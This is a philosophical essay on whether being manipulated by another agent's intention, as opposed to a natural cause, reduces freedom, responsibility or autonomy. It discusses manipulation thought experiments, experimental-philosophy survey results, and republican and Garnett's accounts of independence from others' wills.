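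In one case, a man called Mac is driving a truck carrying a machine that changes people's values by radio signal. His coffee cup accidentally falls on the button, and the signal reaches Claudia, who is asleep on a nearby bus. She later kills her neighbour. If Mac was on his way to manipulate somebody else, nobody was controlling Claudia, and she is not excused on any of these views.

Now suppose that Mac was on his way to Claudia's house and would have pressed the button himself if the cup had not fallen. His intention is now very stably connected to the murder, so Deery and Nahmias's account seems to make him the source of the murder. Yaffe's view also seems to excuse Claudia, since Mac was ready to change her if the accident had not. Her responsibility then depends on whether she was Mac's target, although the same accident changed her in both versions. One could avoid this by requiring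 the manipulator to intervene intentionally. De Marco and Cyr think that this would fit badly with Yaffe's view, because he allows that even a robot with no intentions could track someone.

### What the counterexamples refute

These cases refute the claim that another agent's control explains every case in which manipulation excuses someone. If Sally is not responsible when the psychologists have the wrong address, something other than their control over her must be the reason. But the cases don't refute the claim that control matters, because it could still help excuse people in other cases. De Marco and Cyr themselves say that views focused on manipulators may still succeed, and that every existing view has to accept some counterintuitive result.

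All of these cases also involve a sudden and drastic change in the victim's values. On the bypassing view, that change is already an excuse, so it is hard to tell whether control would matter without the change. Ernie's story is a better test because Diana didn't replace any of his values. Suppose she tries to make a zygote that will grow into a man who returns the wallet, but her hand slips and she makes Ernie, who keeps it. Or suppose she is a beginner whose zygotes turn out more or less at random. It is hard to see why either of these Ernies would be less free than Bernie.

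If the original Ernie does seem less free, then, it is probably because Diana got what she was aiming at and could have got something else, as we would expect if control matters. By contrast, Sally seems no more responsible when the psychologists' plan fails. The two patterns are compatible, since a person might lose one thing when a drastic change bypasses her judgment and another when someone else controls what she becomes. People who see no difference between the original Ernie and Bernie will not be persuaded. Even those who do see one may be reacting to Ernie's lack of independence from Diana, not to a lack of self-control.

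Ordinary designers have far less control than Diana. If the company sent brochures to ten thousand lawyers and sold houses to fifty of them, it might predict and adjust its total sales quite well but have very little control over any particular buyer. Its success with Nora would then be closer to the beginner's luck with Nelida. If the company instead studied Nora for two years, changed its approach whenever her interest faded, and could have sold her a ski lodge just as easily, it had a kind of control over her that a fever could not have.

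## Do people judge a person's influence differently from nature's?

Philosophers who argue about Sally, Ernie and Plum often appeal to what most people would say about them. Researchers have tested these appeals by showing people short stories online and asking how free or responsible the characters are. They hardly ever ask about autonomy, so their results bear on Nora's case only indirectly. But the results can show whether people excuse someone more readily when another person caused her act than when nature did, and which features of that other person matter.

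### The tourist and the pigeon

*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments with 480 people in each. In one of the stories used, Cedric is having breakfast at an outdoor table in Manhattan, across from a businessman. A tourist who dislikes New Yorkers drops a pill from the top of a skyscraper into a cup of coffee on the table. The pill makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone. He knocks the table over to kill Cedric, who hits his head and dies, as the tourist planned.

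In another version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee. The coffee splashes the businessman, who would rather kill someone than be scalded, and he kills Cedric in the same way.

Each participant read one version of one of six such stories. They rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that each character was morally responsible for the death, brought it about of his own free will, deserved blame and caused it. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings into one score. Across the six stories, the person in the businessman's position scored 5.74 when an animal, an object or a robot had prompted him to act, and 3.52 when a manipulator had. His free will rating fell from 5.62 to 2.64.

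The tourist differs from the pigeon in many ways, so the other six experiments added his features roughly one at a time. The scores below are for the businessman and his counterparts in the other stories.

| Feature added to the first cause | Example | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being human | A tourist, not a pigeon, accidentally drops the nut | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| Acting intentionally | The tourist throws away a bad nut | 3.96 | 3.63 |
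| Foresight | He foresees that the businessman will jump up | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| Intending the other person's act | He wants to fluster the businessman | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Intending the death | He wants the businessman to kill Cedric | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Bypassing | He uses the drugged pill instead of a nut | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Scores in different rows are not directly comparable because the businessman is only startled in the first row but is a murderer in the last three. Within the rows, the first three features made no significant difference. Intending the businessman's act lowered his score a little. Intending the death did so only when the businessman also intended it. Bypassing had by far the largest effect, accounting for 13 percent of the variation in scores that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 2 percent for intending the businessman's act.

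The smaller effects need some caution. The story in which the tourist plans the death but uses only a nut appears in two of the experiments, and the businessman scored 4.87 in one and 5.42 in the other. The gap between these two groups, which read the same stories, is about as large as the effect of intending the death. The story in which the businessman is drugged also appears in two experiments, but he scored 3.52 and 3.63, so the effect of bypassing looks much more reliable.

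These results count against the view that people react mainly to the designer. A pigeon can't intend anything, so only designers can produce the effects of intention, and those effects are small. Bypassing someone's reason has a large effect, but a natural cause could do that too, as Murray and Lombrozo point out. They didn't test such a case. In all their stories with bypassing, a person does it on purpose. Testing it would have required a version in which the drugged pill rolls off the skyscraper by accident, comparable to the storm in Natalie's story.

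They also found that each agent's intention affected the other's score. When the tourist only wanted to fluster the businessman, the tourist's score was 5.43 if the businessman merely foresaw Cedric's death and 4.95 if he intended it. The businessman formed that intention after the tourist had acted, so it can't have given him any control over the tourist. People may therefore hold each of two agents less responsible whenever the other also meant something to happen, whether or not either manipulated the other. The first agent's intention affected the second agent's score significantly more than the second's affected the first's only in the two experiments with bypassing.

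Murray and Lombrozo use their results against the manipulation argument. In the stories where the businessman means to kill, his average score fell below the scale's midpoint only when someone had bypassed his reason. Ordinary causes in a deterministic world don't generally bypass people's reason, so an incompatibilist who relies on these judgments has to give up the no-difference premise. But a person could accept this and still think that Sally is no worse off than Natalie.

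### An intended famine and an accidental one

Phillips and Shaw (2015), in *Manipulating morality*, came closer to isolating the designer's intention. They told 78 people about a small Eastern European country in the 1950s where the government destroys farm machinery and burns food stores. In the famine that follows, a group of industrial workers hear that a village over the border has plenty of food. They raid it, rob the farmers and kill innocent people. In one version, the government causes the famine to make the workers attack. In the other, it causes the famine by mistake while trying to make the country richer, and feels terrible about the result.

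The workers know nothing of the government's plans in either version, and they are equally hungry in both. Participants still blamed them less when the government had planned the attack (4.35) than when it had not (5.32), a moderate effect of about 0.6 standard deviations.

In a second study, with 334 people, the government always planned to attack a particular village. In one version the workers raided that village, and in the other they raided a different one on the opposite side of the country. Participants blamed the workers slightly less when they did exactly what the government wanted (3.89) than when they departed from its plan (4.27).

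An earlier experiment by Lagnado and Channon helps to show which intentions matter. In it, a wife gives her sick husband an overdose and then calls an ambulance, but the ambulance centre ignores the call and he dies. People blamed the centre no less when the wife meant to kill him than when the overdose was an accident. Phillips and Shaw suggest this is because the wife wanted her husband dead but did not want the centre to ignore her call. The government, by contrast, intended the workers to act as they did.

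People caused both famines, so strictly speaking these studies compare intended human influence with accidental human influence. Murray and Lombrozo found that a nut affected the businessman's score equally whether a person or a pigeon accidentally dropped it. A drought would therefore probably have excused the workers about as much as the government's blunder did.

### Bill and Dr. Z

A study closer to Nora's case compared a desire that came from a designer with the same desire arising by chance. In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada (2011) told 240 people about Bill, who hates a woman called Mrs. White. After thinking carefully about his values, Bill kills her and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. In one version, a scientist called Dr. Z took Bill from an orphanage as a baby and secretly scripted his upbringing to make him want to kill her. In the other, another family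 adopted Bill just before Dr. Z could do this, and he came to hate Mrs. White completely by chance.

When chance was responsible for the hatred, 91 percent agreed that Bill killed of his own free will. When Dr. Z was responsible, only 36 percent did. This looks like strong evidence that designers matter, but Sripada thinks most of it comes from what readers assumed about Bill's mind. He asked them two further sets of questions:

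- whether Bill had *corrupted information*, meaning that his upbringing had fed him falsehoods or kept him ignorant of morality and of non-violent ways to act
- whether the killing conflicted with Bill's *deep self*, the person he really was underneath

People who thought Bill had either problem tended to think he wasn't free. Together, the two judgments statistically accounted for 82 percent of the difference between the versions, and the remaining difference was not significant.

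Sripada then gave 120 other people the Dr. Z version with an extra paragraph saying that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs. White and had desires and values like anyone else. This time, 66 percent said he killed of his own free will. Dr. Z's plan was the same as before, so much of its original effect must have come from what readers thought the plan had done to Bill. But 66 percent is still significantly less than 91 percent.

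Sripada attributes the remaining gap to readers who still thought the killing conflicted with Bill's deep self. The way he measured this conflict makes his explanation less convincing. Two of the three deep-self questions mention Dr. Z, and one is whether Bill killed only because Dr. Z wanted him to. People who had read that Dr. Z never carried out his plan would naturally say no. The questions may therefore have measured whether readers thought Dr. Z was in charge. If so, someone who thinks designers matter would expect the same result.

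Sripada's questions about the deep self are also the closest these surveys come to asking about autonomy, since they concern whether a desire is really the person's own. Even without the extra paragraph, only 38 percent of those who read about Dr. Z's upbringing agreed, on average, that the killing conflicted with Bill's deep self, while 63 percent agreed that Bill had corrupted information. Sripada suspects that readers would not find Ernie unfree at all, because Diana created Ernie's whole mind and did not cover up an earlier self.

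### A tumour, an infection and an unusual upbringing

In *Pereboom and premises*, Feltz (2013) tested all four of Professor Plum's histories in two experiments and found that the general pattern of answers did not support Pereboom's predictions. According to Murray and Lombrozo, people's judgments about free will, responsibility and blame differed significantly across the four cases, although Pereboom's argument requires them to be alike. The average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only when someone directly and intentionally manipulated Plum. When Feltz replaced the manipulator with a brain tumour, people excused Plum significantly less.

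The tumour result is the best direct evidence that people treat a designer differently from a natural force that does the same thing. But it conflicts with an unpublished experiment by Gunnar Björnsson, in which an infection reduced people's judgments of freedom and responsibility as much as a manipulator did. *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* reports this result and also points out that Plum is different from everyone around him in Pereboom's first three cases, whereas determinism applies to everybody in the fourth. People may excuse Plum in the first three cases partly because something has happened to him alone.

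To test this, the experimenters wrote stories about Katie, who kills a man because her upbringing, or the past and the laws of nature, caused her to want to. In some versions only Katie's behaviour has such causes, and in others everyone's does. Of 400 people recruited, 273 passed the comprehension checks. On average, they rated Katie's freedom and responsibility at 4.83 when she was the only one and 5.67 when everyone was like her. Ratings did not differ significantly between the upbringing and laws-of-nature versions.

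This experiment is a weak test of whether designers matter, because the people who raised Katie did not intend her to kill anyone. It is a better test of the worry about unusual people. Perhaps readers excuse Katie if doing the right thing was harder for her than for those around her. If so, a fever that changed only Nora might excuse her more than advertising that everybody sees, even though only the advertising has a designer.

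### What the comparison leaves out

Deery and Nahmias think that Diana is the causal source of what Ernie does, and they cite the studies of the businessman and the workers to support this view. They conclude that people are much less likely to excuse someone when the cause resembles a physical event than when it resembles a manipulator who intends the result.

De Marco and Cyr reply that the two stories about the businessman differ in more than the presence of a manipulator. The pill gives a presumably normal man a desperate desire to kill, while the nut only provokes a man already willing to kill to avoid a scalding. People might excuse the man in the pill story because he has changed so much, as they might excuse Natalie. De Marco and Cyr also point out that the difference in blame for the workers was small, and that the famine did not radically change anyone's values.

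The objection to comparing the pill with the nut is right, and the experiment on bypassing strengthens it. In that experiment, a tourist plans the death in both the pill and nut versions, so having a designer can't explain the difference between them. Replacing the tourist's nut with the pill still lowered the businessman's score by 1.8 points, most of the 2.2-point gap between the tourist with the pill and the pigeon with the nut.

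The famine studies are harder to dismiss. The workers are the same people in both versions, so a difference in how much they changed can't explain why participants blamed them less in one. The effect also seems too large to ignore, at about one point in both the first study and the last, which had 300 people and used four different stories. Deery and Nahmias are probably right that people give some weight to a designer's intention, but these studies don't show that people would hold Natalie responsible.

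### Does a culprit draw blame away from the victim?

Readers may excuse the victim because they are focused on blaming the manipulator. This is a debunking explanation, because it accounts for their judgment without assuming that the judgment is correct.

In its simplest form, the explanation treats responsibility as a fixed sum, so that if the tourist gets 70 percent, only 30 percent is left for the businessman. De Marco and Cyr reply that someone who thinks manipulators matter need not accept this, and cite arguments against it by Alex Kaiserman and Carolina Sartorio. People also seem to hold each agent responsible on separate grounds, so holding one more responsible need not mean holding the other less responsible. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents (2020)* suggests that they hold the person who decides on an act responsible for his intentions, and the person who carries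 it out responsible partly because she chooses when and how to do it and directly causes the result.

The scores don't behave like shares of a fixed sum either. When the tourist switched from the nut to the pill, the businessman's score fell by 1.8 points but the tourist's rose by only 0.6. This isn't decisive, because the tourist's score was already close to the top of the scale. The study with two villages gives better evidence. Participants blamed the government about equally whether the workers attacked the right village or the wrong one (6.05 and 6.01), but they blamed the workers less when it was the right one. The workers' blame therefore fell without a matching rise in the government's.

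Phillips and Shaw tested the explanation more directly with 405 people and four stories. They asked whether the government, or its counterpart in the other stories, had acted wrongly, and whether it had *made* the others act as they did. A designer's intention lowered blame for the people influenced by about 0.7 points. Answers to the second question statistically accounted for about 0.5 of this drop, and answers about wrongdoing for almost none. This counts against the idea that people blame those influenced less because they blame a wrongdoer instead.

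This study is weaker evidence that seeing someone as controlled leads people to excuse him. The same participants answered all the questions within minutes, and some might have decided to excuse the workers first, then justified this by saying that the government made the workers do it. In an earlier study with 123 people, Phillips and Shaw tested for this reverse order and did not find it, but the result was close. The statistical interval for their preferred order just excluded zero, and the interval for the reverse order just included it.

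A story with a blameless manipulator, such as the madman Mele suggested, would be a cleaner test. If people excuse the victim because a culprit draws the blame away, they should excuse the madman's victim no more than the victim of an accident. One of Murray and Lombrozo's experiments provides part of this test. The tourist wants only to fluster the businessman and has no idea that anyone will die, yet the businessman's score still fell slightly. But the tourist is still to blame for dropping something off a skyscraper to annoy him. The businessman's intentions had a similar effect on the tourist's score, which could also be a sign of blame moving between them.

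Murray and Lombrozo explain that two-way effect differently. If a hockey player deliberately deflects a teammate's shot into the net, the teammate seems less responsible for the goal than if the puck had hit the player by accident. They think this is because the goal depended less on the teammate's shot, since the player was trying to score and might have done so anyway. This would explain why intentions matter in both directions without assuming that people divide up a fixed amount of responsibility.

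### What these judgments are evidence of

Sripada argues that surveys are useful because people are bad at identifying what causes their own reactions. A philosopher may correctly report that Plum seems unfree to her but be wrong about which part of the story makes him seem so. Pereboom's argument depends on what best explains that reaction. If people stop seeing the victim as unfree once they learn that his mind is undamaged, as happened with many of the people Sripada surveyed, then the victim's lack of ultimate control over his desires is a poor explanation.

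But the surveys can't show whether people's reactions are correct, and the reactions aren't very stable. Nichols (2011), in *Experimental Philosophy and the Problem of Free Will*, reports that people tend to say determinism would undermine responsibility when asked in the abstract, but tend to say the opposite when asked about a particular wrongdoer. Feltz (2015), in *Experimental philosophy of actual and counterfactual free will intuitions*, found that people's beliefs about free will in the actual world hardly predicted what they said about an imaginary person whose act was determined. The correlation was 0.13 among 106 people, and between 0.22 and 0.35 in later experiments.

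The weight people give to intentions also varies. In *Mental states*, a review of research on how people judge wrongdoers, Kupfer and colleagues (2026) find that it depends on culture, the kind of wrong and the relationship between the people involved. For example, signs that an act was unintentional count for more when the wrongdoer is a relative than a stranger. The participants in the studies by Murray and Lombrozo and by Phillips and Shaw were all recruited in the United States, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

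Drawing a conclusion about autonomy from these answers is harder still, since a person can be blameworthy for acting on a desire that isn't her own. The last of the famine studies suggests how people might separate the two questions. Participants were much more likely to agree that the government made the workers attack when it had planned the attack (5.27, against 3.51 when the famine was an accident, averaged over four such stories). They seem to have seen the workers as more under the government's control, but they did not think that hunger and the rest of the situation had put the workers under any more pressure.

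## Is being subject to another's will a loss in itself?

Readers who thought that the scheming government made the workers attack may have noticed that the workers were carrying out someone else's purpose, and that this matters apart from any hunger or bad reasoning. One tradition in political philosophy holds that being subject to another's will is bad for a person in itself. On this view, a fever can't harm Nora in this way because it has no will.

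### Things, people and masters

In his treatise on education, Jean-Jacques Rousseau separates dependence on things, such as food and weather, from dependence on people. He thinks that everyone's dependence on things does no damage to freedom, but that dependence on people corrupts both master and servant. He thinks children feel the difference. A child will accept being told that there is none left of something he wants, unless he suspects a lie, but he rebels against another person's ill will. Rousseau's political remedy was to make law as impersonal as nature. In a 1764 passage reproduced in the Académie de Besançon's *Independance et autonomie chez Rousseau* (2023), he writes that a free people has leaders but no masters, and that the force of the laws saves it from having to obey men.

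Rousseau's advice to teachers fits badly with this. He says the tutor should never give the child an order, but should arrange the child's surroundings so that the child thinks he is in charge while wanting only what the tutor wants him to want. Rousseau says openly that no subjection is so perfect as one that keeps the appearance of freedom. The pupil believes that he depends only on things, but he depends on a person who controls those things. Nora spent two years in much the same position. The tutor has solved the problem if dependence on people is bad only because it breeds resentment, but he has made it worse if such dependence is bad in itself.

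In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) counts a person as unfree, in the political sense, only when other people stop her from doing something. He says it would be eccentric to call a man enslaved because he is blind or can't jump ten feet. Similarly, if a man's poverty were a kind of disease, like lameness, we would not naturally say that he lacked the freedom to buy bread. We say so only if we believe that other people's arrangements keep him poor. Two equally poor men can therefore differ in freedom because of what made them poor. Berlin separates human causes from natural ones without requiring that anyone intended the result, so a famine that a government caused by mistake would count as having a human cause.

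This first concept of liberty is about options, and the company took none away from Nora. Berlin's second concept is about who rules a person, which he separates from how much room she has to act. He describes a wish to be "the instrument of my own, not of other men's acts of will", which is close to Nora's complaint. In the same passage, however, he mentions a wish not to be acted on by external nature, and a fever could frustrate that wish. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced on a Wolfson College page on *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he describes the second idea more narrowly, as wanting to govern oneself and not be "pushed around by other people".

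Philip Pettit thinks Berlin should have gone further. Hobbes had held that a person is free to choose if the option she prefers is open. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by ceasing to want to leave, so he required every option, or door, to be open. In *The instability of freedom as noninterference* (2011), Pettit argues that if open doors were enough, a prisoner could free herself by charming the doorkeeper. He concludes that freedom also requires that nobody have the power to shut the doors, which he calls non-domination. Prospect's *Book review Just Freedom by Philip Pettit* describes his example of Nora, the wife in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald has tremendous power over her but denies her nothing, and Pettit thinks she is still not free. On his view, an impersonal cause such as a flood can limit what a person is able to do with her freedom, but it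 can't dominate her.

Domination is a power that someone currently holds over another person. If the company went bankrupt the day after Nora moved, it would no longer have power over her, but she would still be acting on the desire it picked for her. To explain what is wrong in that case, we need an account of how someone can be subject to another's will through her own desires.

### When another's will is foreign

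Garnett gives the most detailed account of this kind. He uses "autonomy" or "social autonomy" for what we have been calling independence from others. He begins with the idea of getting someone to do something. One person gets another to do something when the second does it because the first acted in order to bring it about. If a printer's leaflet about sea birds happens to prompt Nora to visit the coast, the printer has influenced her but has not got her to do anything.

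Most ways of getting people to do things are harmless, so Garnett needs to pick out the ones that subject a person to a foreign will. He uses two tests, one for each way of getting someone to do something. The first way is to change her options with a threat or an offer. This does not subject her to anyone's will if she believes she could refuse without suffering consequences that would make refusal unreasonable. So neither a trivial threat nor a simple request subjects her to another's will.

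The other way is to change what she wants, and here Garnett applies the *conformity of wills condition*. In the version from *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett says that an influencer does not subject someone to his will if both of these are true:

- She is capable of understanding that he intends to get her to do the thing by certain means.
- If she knew this, she would not repudiate his intention.

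A person's acceptance must not itself result from subjection to another's will. The definition therefore refers to itself, but the chain of references ends, because people have acted on one another only a finite number of times.

The hypnotist whom a smoker hires to help him quit passes this test, although hypnosis is not rational persuasion. If she also slipped in a desire to buy her book, that part of the treatment would fail. People usually accept attempts to persuade them with good reasons, but not always. Garnett imagines a father who does not want anyone to convince him that his missing child is probably dead. Someone who convinces him anyway, with excellent evidence, subjects him to a foreign will. Many people are happy for charities to appeal to their emotions, though. Most would reject the intentions of a high-pressure salesman, so his will is foreign to them. The condition therefore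 often gives the same result as the bypassing view, but for a different reason. It depends on whether the target would accept being influenced in that way, and people happen to dislike most methods that get around their judgment.

Garnett's condition also differs from Christman's test, which counts Nora's desire as her own if she still wants the sea after learning about the company. Garnett asks whether she would reject the company's intention to get her to move through planted articles and a hired friend. She would, so she was subject to a foreign will even though she keeps the desire. If a fever had caused the desire, there would be no intention for her to reject.

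It follows that the same campaign can subject one buyer to the company's will and not another. A man who found out about the campaign and said he would have done the same in the company's place was not subject to a foreign will. This is plausible if he is confident and likes salesmen. It is less plausible if someone accepts whatever others do to her because she thinks little of herself. The rule about tainted acceptance covers her case if an earlier manipulator gave her that low opinion, but nothing in the condition covers it if she was born diffident.

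### Being easy to rule

Garnett can still explain what is wrong in the diffident woman's case, because he thinks a person's autonomy over her whole life depends on how well she can resist foreign wills, not on whether she has so far escaped them. He takes this idea from Pettit's republican tradition and extends it from threats to manipulation. A slave whose owner leaves him alone still badly lacks autonomy, since the owner could take control at any time. Similarly, a gullible person whom nobody has ever tried to manipulate isn't autonomous, because only luck has protected her.

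Garnett calls anything that makes a person harder to subject to another's will an *autonomy trait*. Legal protection is one, and so is confidence in one's own competence. In the 1944 film *Gaslight*, a husband makes his wife believe she is losing her mind so that she will not discover his crimes. Once she distrusts her own judgment, she gives up a belief as soon as he contradicts it. Some autonomy traits are unattractive. An arrogant man who never takes advice is very hard to manipulate, and a hermit may be harder still, but few people would want to become either for the sake of independence. Garnett thinks a good life needs enough independence rather than as much as possible, because love, friendship and community matter too.

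These two measures can give different results in Nora's case. She may be a shrewd, well-protected lawyer whom hardly anyone could push around, but who had the bad luck to meet a company that could devote two years to influencing her. She would then be highly autonomous but subject to a foreign will in one decision. That one occasion matters a great deal because the decision was about where to live and what to do for decades.

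### How much subjection

According to Garnett, the degree to which a person is subject to another's will depends on how strongly she would reject the influencer's intention, how much the influence raises the probability that she does what he intends, and how specific his intention is. For example, someone who gets you to stay in your room subjects you to his will more than someone who gets you to stay in the country, because he leaves less up to you.

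Suppose the company raised the chance that Nora would move to the coast from 5 percent to 60 percent, and wanted her to buy a particular house there. It scores high on the second and third variables, and her anger suggests that it also scores high on the first. If it had run its campaign after she had already decided to move, the second variable would have been zero, and the company would not have got her to do anything. The clumsy mother hardly changed the odds, so she has subjected her daughter to her will very little, even if the daughter would hate the scheme.

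Garnett gives no formula for combining the variables, but they seem to be multiplied rather than added, since subjection disappears, or nearly does, when any one of them falls to zero. Still, it is hard to say whether a mother who makes it almost certain that her daughter will love the sea, in some form or other, rules her more than a company that has a 60 percent chance of selling her one particular house.

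The second variable is close to the tracking by which, according to Yaffe, manipulators take away freedom. Garnett says that Yaffe is almost right, but objects to his describing the loss as a loss of options. Nora never got to choose among characters, so a manipulator who makes one character much more likely makes her more subject to his will without removing an option. A gene, however powerful, does not reduce her independence, because it does not subject her to anyone's will.

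### Two schools

Parents and teachers shape children on purpose, often in ways the children would reject. A parent who teaches a toddler not to throw food also affects how the child will behave at the table forty years later. If acting on a desire that someone deliberately gave you makes you subject to that person's will, then nearly every adult is still subject to their parents' will, and Ernie is no worse off than the rest of us.

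Garnett accepts that children are subject to foreign wills and that adults never escape their upbringing completely. But he denies that everyone is subject to foreign wills to the same degree, and he uses two imaginary schools to show why. Indoctrination High instils beliefs and values as a rigid system that its pupils never learn to question. Enlightened College also teaches what it takes to be true and good, but it presents this as open to revision, and it trains and encourages pupils to criticize what they hear.

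A typical graduate of Enlightened College is less subject to her teachers' will than a graduate of Indoctrination High, in three ways. First, many of the beliefs her teachers gave her have changed, often in directions they could not have foreseen, so when she acts on the new ones she isn't doing what they intended. Garnett stresses that each revision gives her a new standpoint from which to revise other beliefs. Second, even the beliefs she has kept were never certain to last, so her teachers raised the probability of her acting on them by less. Third, her teachers' intention was less specific. Teachers at both schools want pupils to believe what is true, but for those at Indoctrination High that means a fixed list of doctrines, while those at Enlightened College want pupils to believe whatever turns out to be true.

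Even if the graduate of Indoctrination High looks back on his schooling with gratitude, that gratitude does not free him from subjection, because the school produced it too.

Garnett thinks critical thinking matters for autonomy because it makes a person less predictable to the people who raised her. Most philosophers who value it for autonomy think of it instead as the part of a person that should be in charge. Garnett imagines a teacher who implants devices in his pupils' brains that generate beliefs at random. He accepts that the pupils would be largely independent of the teacher's will, even though they would live terrible lives, crippled by irrationality. Unpredictability alone is a strange thing to want, and the example shows how much of the appeal of Enlightened College comes from the good reasoning it teaches.

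An ordinary indoctrinator has to close his pupils' minds because he can't foresee what open-minded pupils will do. Diana can foresee what Ernie will do, so he can question and revise his values as freely as any graduate of Enlightened College while she keeps at least as much control over him as Indoctrination High has over its pupils. If a parent could predict a child's development in this way, for instance from the child's genes, an open-minded upbringing would no longer be enough to protect the child's independence.

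### What a culture wants

Garnett applies the lesson of the two schools to families and cultures. People can criticize their culture only from within it, but a culture that teaches them to criticize it gives its older members less control over what the younger ones become.

A culture also differs from a school in a way Garnett does not develop. A school has teachers with a plan, while a culture has many people trying to influence each other toward different things. In Nora's fishing town, her grandmother wanted her to be devout, the swimming coach wanted medals and the harbour master wanted cheap deckhands. Together they did much to make her love the sea, but each had only a small effect, most were aiming at something else, and none could have controlled their combined influence. By Garnett's three variables, the town influenced her enormously but subjected her to almost no one's will.

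The result changes if the people who shape a culture all want the same thing. Suppose a sect runs the town, agrees on what every girl should become, and corrects any girl who departs from it. The sect then acts as a single designer. In other cultures, which fall between the sect and the fishing town, nobody coordinates but most people push the same way. Garnett discusses a woman whose upbringing taught her always to put men's needs above her own. He wants to say that her values may be authentically hers even though she lacks self-rule in important respects. His account supports this if her parents and preachers each meant to make her deferential, although he does not say how to add up their separate contributions. But if she picked up the habit by copying her mother, and nobody meant her to, there was no intention for her to reject.

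She may still be subject to a foreign will in the other way, through her options. Garnett describes a man who flies into violent rages when he doesn't get what he wants, so that his wife's only reasonable choice is to satisfy him. He hardly thinks about her and doesn't intend to control her, but she is subject to his will because his desires bring about her efforts to meet them. Garnett therefore requires an intention when the influence works on what a person wants, but not when it works through threats to what she can reasonably do. A critic of custom might find this distinction arbitrary, but it fits the thought that a person with no interest in Nora's desires can't have chosen them for her.

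### Does the self return by the back door?

Steven Weimer argues that Garnett implicitly relies on the idea he set out to replace, that autonomy is rule by the self. According to the conformity of wills condition, an influence stops being foreign when the person would accept it. Weimer asks why her acceptance should have this effect when other protections against manipulation, such as her legal rights, do not. He thinks the obvious explanation is that her reflective attitudes are part of the self that ought to rule, so when she reflectively approves of an influence, she makes it her own.

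Garnett (2014), in *Autonomy as Social Independence*, replies that he needs only a shallow distinction between one person's attitudes and another's. Your intention is foreign to me unless it fits with some attitude of mine, and "mine" covers whatever goes on in my mental life. My legal rights can't make your intention fit with my will, because they are not part of it. Suppose Betty hides Jane's car keys to stop her driving drunk, and Jane drunkenly protests. Betty is right to hide the keys, and Jane would approve if she were sober. But on Garnett's view Jane is still subject to a foreign will that evening, even if her protest is irrational or fails to express her true self.

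Describing the evening this way avoids a danger Berlin warned about. He argued that a theory of a person's "real" self lets others coerce her and then claim that she chose what they forced on her. He thought it could be right to coerce people for their own good, but he called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if she were different as what she actually chooses. Garnett's shallow standard rules out treating the two as the same.

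The reply answers the charge of a hidden deep self, but its implications for ambivalent people are less clear. Jane might shout at Betty and also be relieved that someone has taken the keys. Both attitudes are hers in the shallow sense. Garnett could say that Jane is subject to Betty's will only to a small degree, since her rejection is half-hearted. This seems right for Jane, but it would be harder to accept for an addict who fiercely rejects help because of a craving that he also fiercely wants to lose. Anyone who says that the craving should count for less is starting to treat some of his attitudes as more truly his than others.

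Weimer's other two arguments concern people who are insane or deeply irrational. He thinks they lack autonomy however well protected they are from manipulation, and that more protection would not give them any. Garnett thinks a profoundly irrational person could live an autonomous life if others protected her and supported her in pursuing her own ends. Committing her to a hospital may be justified, but she loses something by it, and Garnett argues that we can't recognize this loss if we say she had no autonomy to lose. He adds that liberals have always used the idea of autonomy to make room for misfits and eccentrics, and that a person, like a state, may rule herself badly and still rule herself. He does not claim that her consent would be valid or that she would be responsible for what she did.

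Garnett admits that this clash of intuitions is too deep to settle quickly. But much of it disappears if we use separate terms for independence from others and the ability to govern one's life by a stable set of values. Weimer is right that the well-protected patient lacks this ability, and Garnett is right that her independence is worth having even without it.

### After the storm

The same distinction helps with the most obvious objection to treating autonomy as independence. Suppose an electromagnetic storm like the one in Natalie's story destroys the stability of Nora's values, so that she wants to be a lawyer in the morning, a nun in the afternoon and nothing at all by evening. If autonomy were just independence, hers would be intact, because no one has subjected her to their will. She would also have more autonomy than the Nora whom the company steered to a pleasant life by the sea.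 The first conclusion is absurd, and the second is more so.

Someone who values independence should agree that the storm took away Nora's ability to govern herself, and that this is the much greater loss. But it is a different loss, as the example of the pupils with random beliefs also shows. Berlin similarly thinks that giving up liberty for equality or happiness may be worthwhile, but that it is a confusion to call the gain liberty. Likewise, Nora may have lost something to the company even though she lost far more to the storm.

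The storm would also make Nora less independent indirectly. With no settled values and no confidence in her judgment, she would be easy for the next salesman to take advantage of. On Garnett's view, a person's autonomy consists in how hard she is to subject to another's will, so Nora would lose autonomy even if no salesman came. A fever or a gene could have the same effect. So impersonal causes can reduce independence, but only by making a person more vulnerable to other people.

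It is harder to prove that subjection is bad in itself, apart from what usually comes with it. Garnett's central examples are slaves, victims of domestic abuse, cult members and people living under brutal dictatorships, all of whom also suffer in other ways. The slave with an easygoing owner is a better example, but part of his trouble is that the owner may change his mind. Ernie is the best example, since he has everything Bernie has, but a reader who sees nothing wrong with Ernie's life will find little in Garnett's papers to change her mind. A comparison with deception may help. Many people think it is bad for a woman if her husband deceives her throughout a happy marriage, even if she never finds out. Anyone who agrees accepts that a hidden relation to another person can make a life go worse, and might well think the same of a life that followed somebody else's plan.

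### Less free but still responsible

Garnett replies to the manipulation argument that Ernie is less free than he would have been without Diana, because he is subject to her will. But Ernie may still be morally responsible for what he does, because responsibility does not require independence. Garnett takes this view of responsibility largely from compatibilists such as McKenna and Frankfurt.

Many compatibilists who defend that position admit that it never feels quite right. Garnett thinks this is because it is easy to confuse the claim that people like Ernie may be fair targets for praise and blame with the claim that they are paragons of agency, with nothing missing. A compatibilist who asserts the first seems to be asserting the second too, and the second is false. Once she has admitted that something is badly wrong with Ernie's situation, she can more easily say that he can be blamed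 for stealing the wallet.

The account also explains why Ernie's story seems worse in a deterministic world. Determinism lets Diana be certain of success, and the more likely she is to succeed, the more Ernie is subject to her will. This gives no reason to worry about determinism in ordinary life, where manipulators have to rely on rough guesses whether or not determinism is true. An indeterministic will would help protect Ernie from Diana, but it would not have helped Nora against the company.

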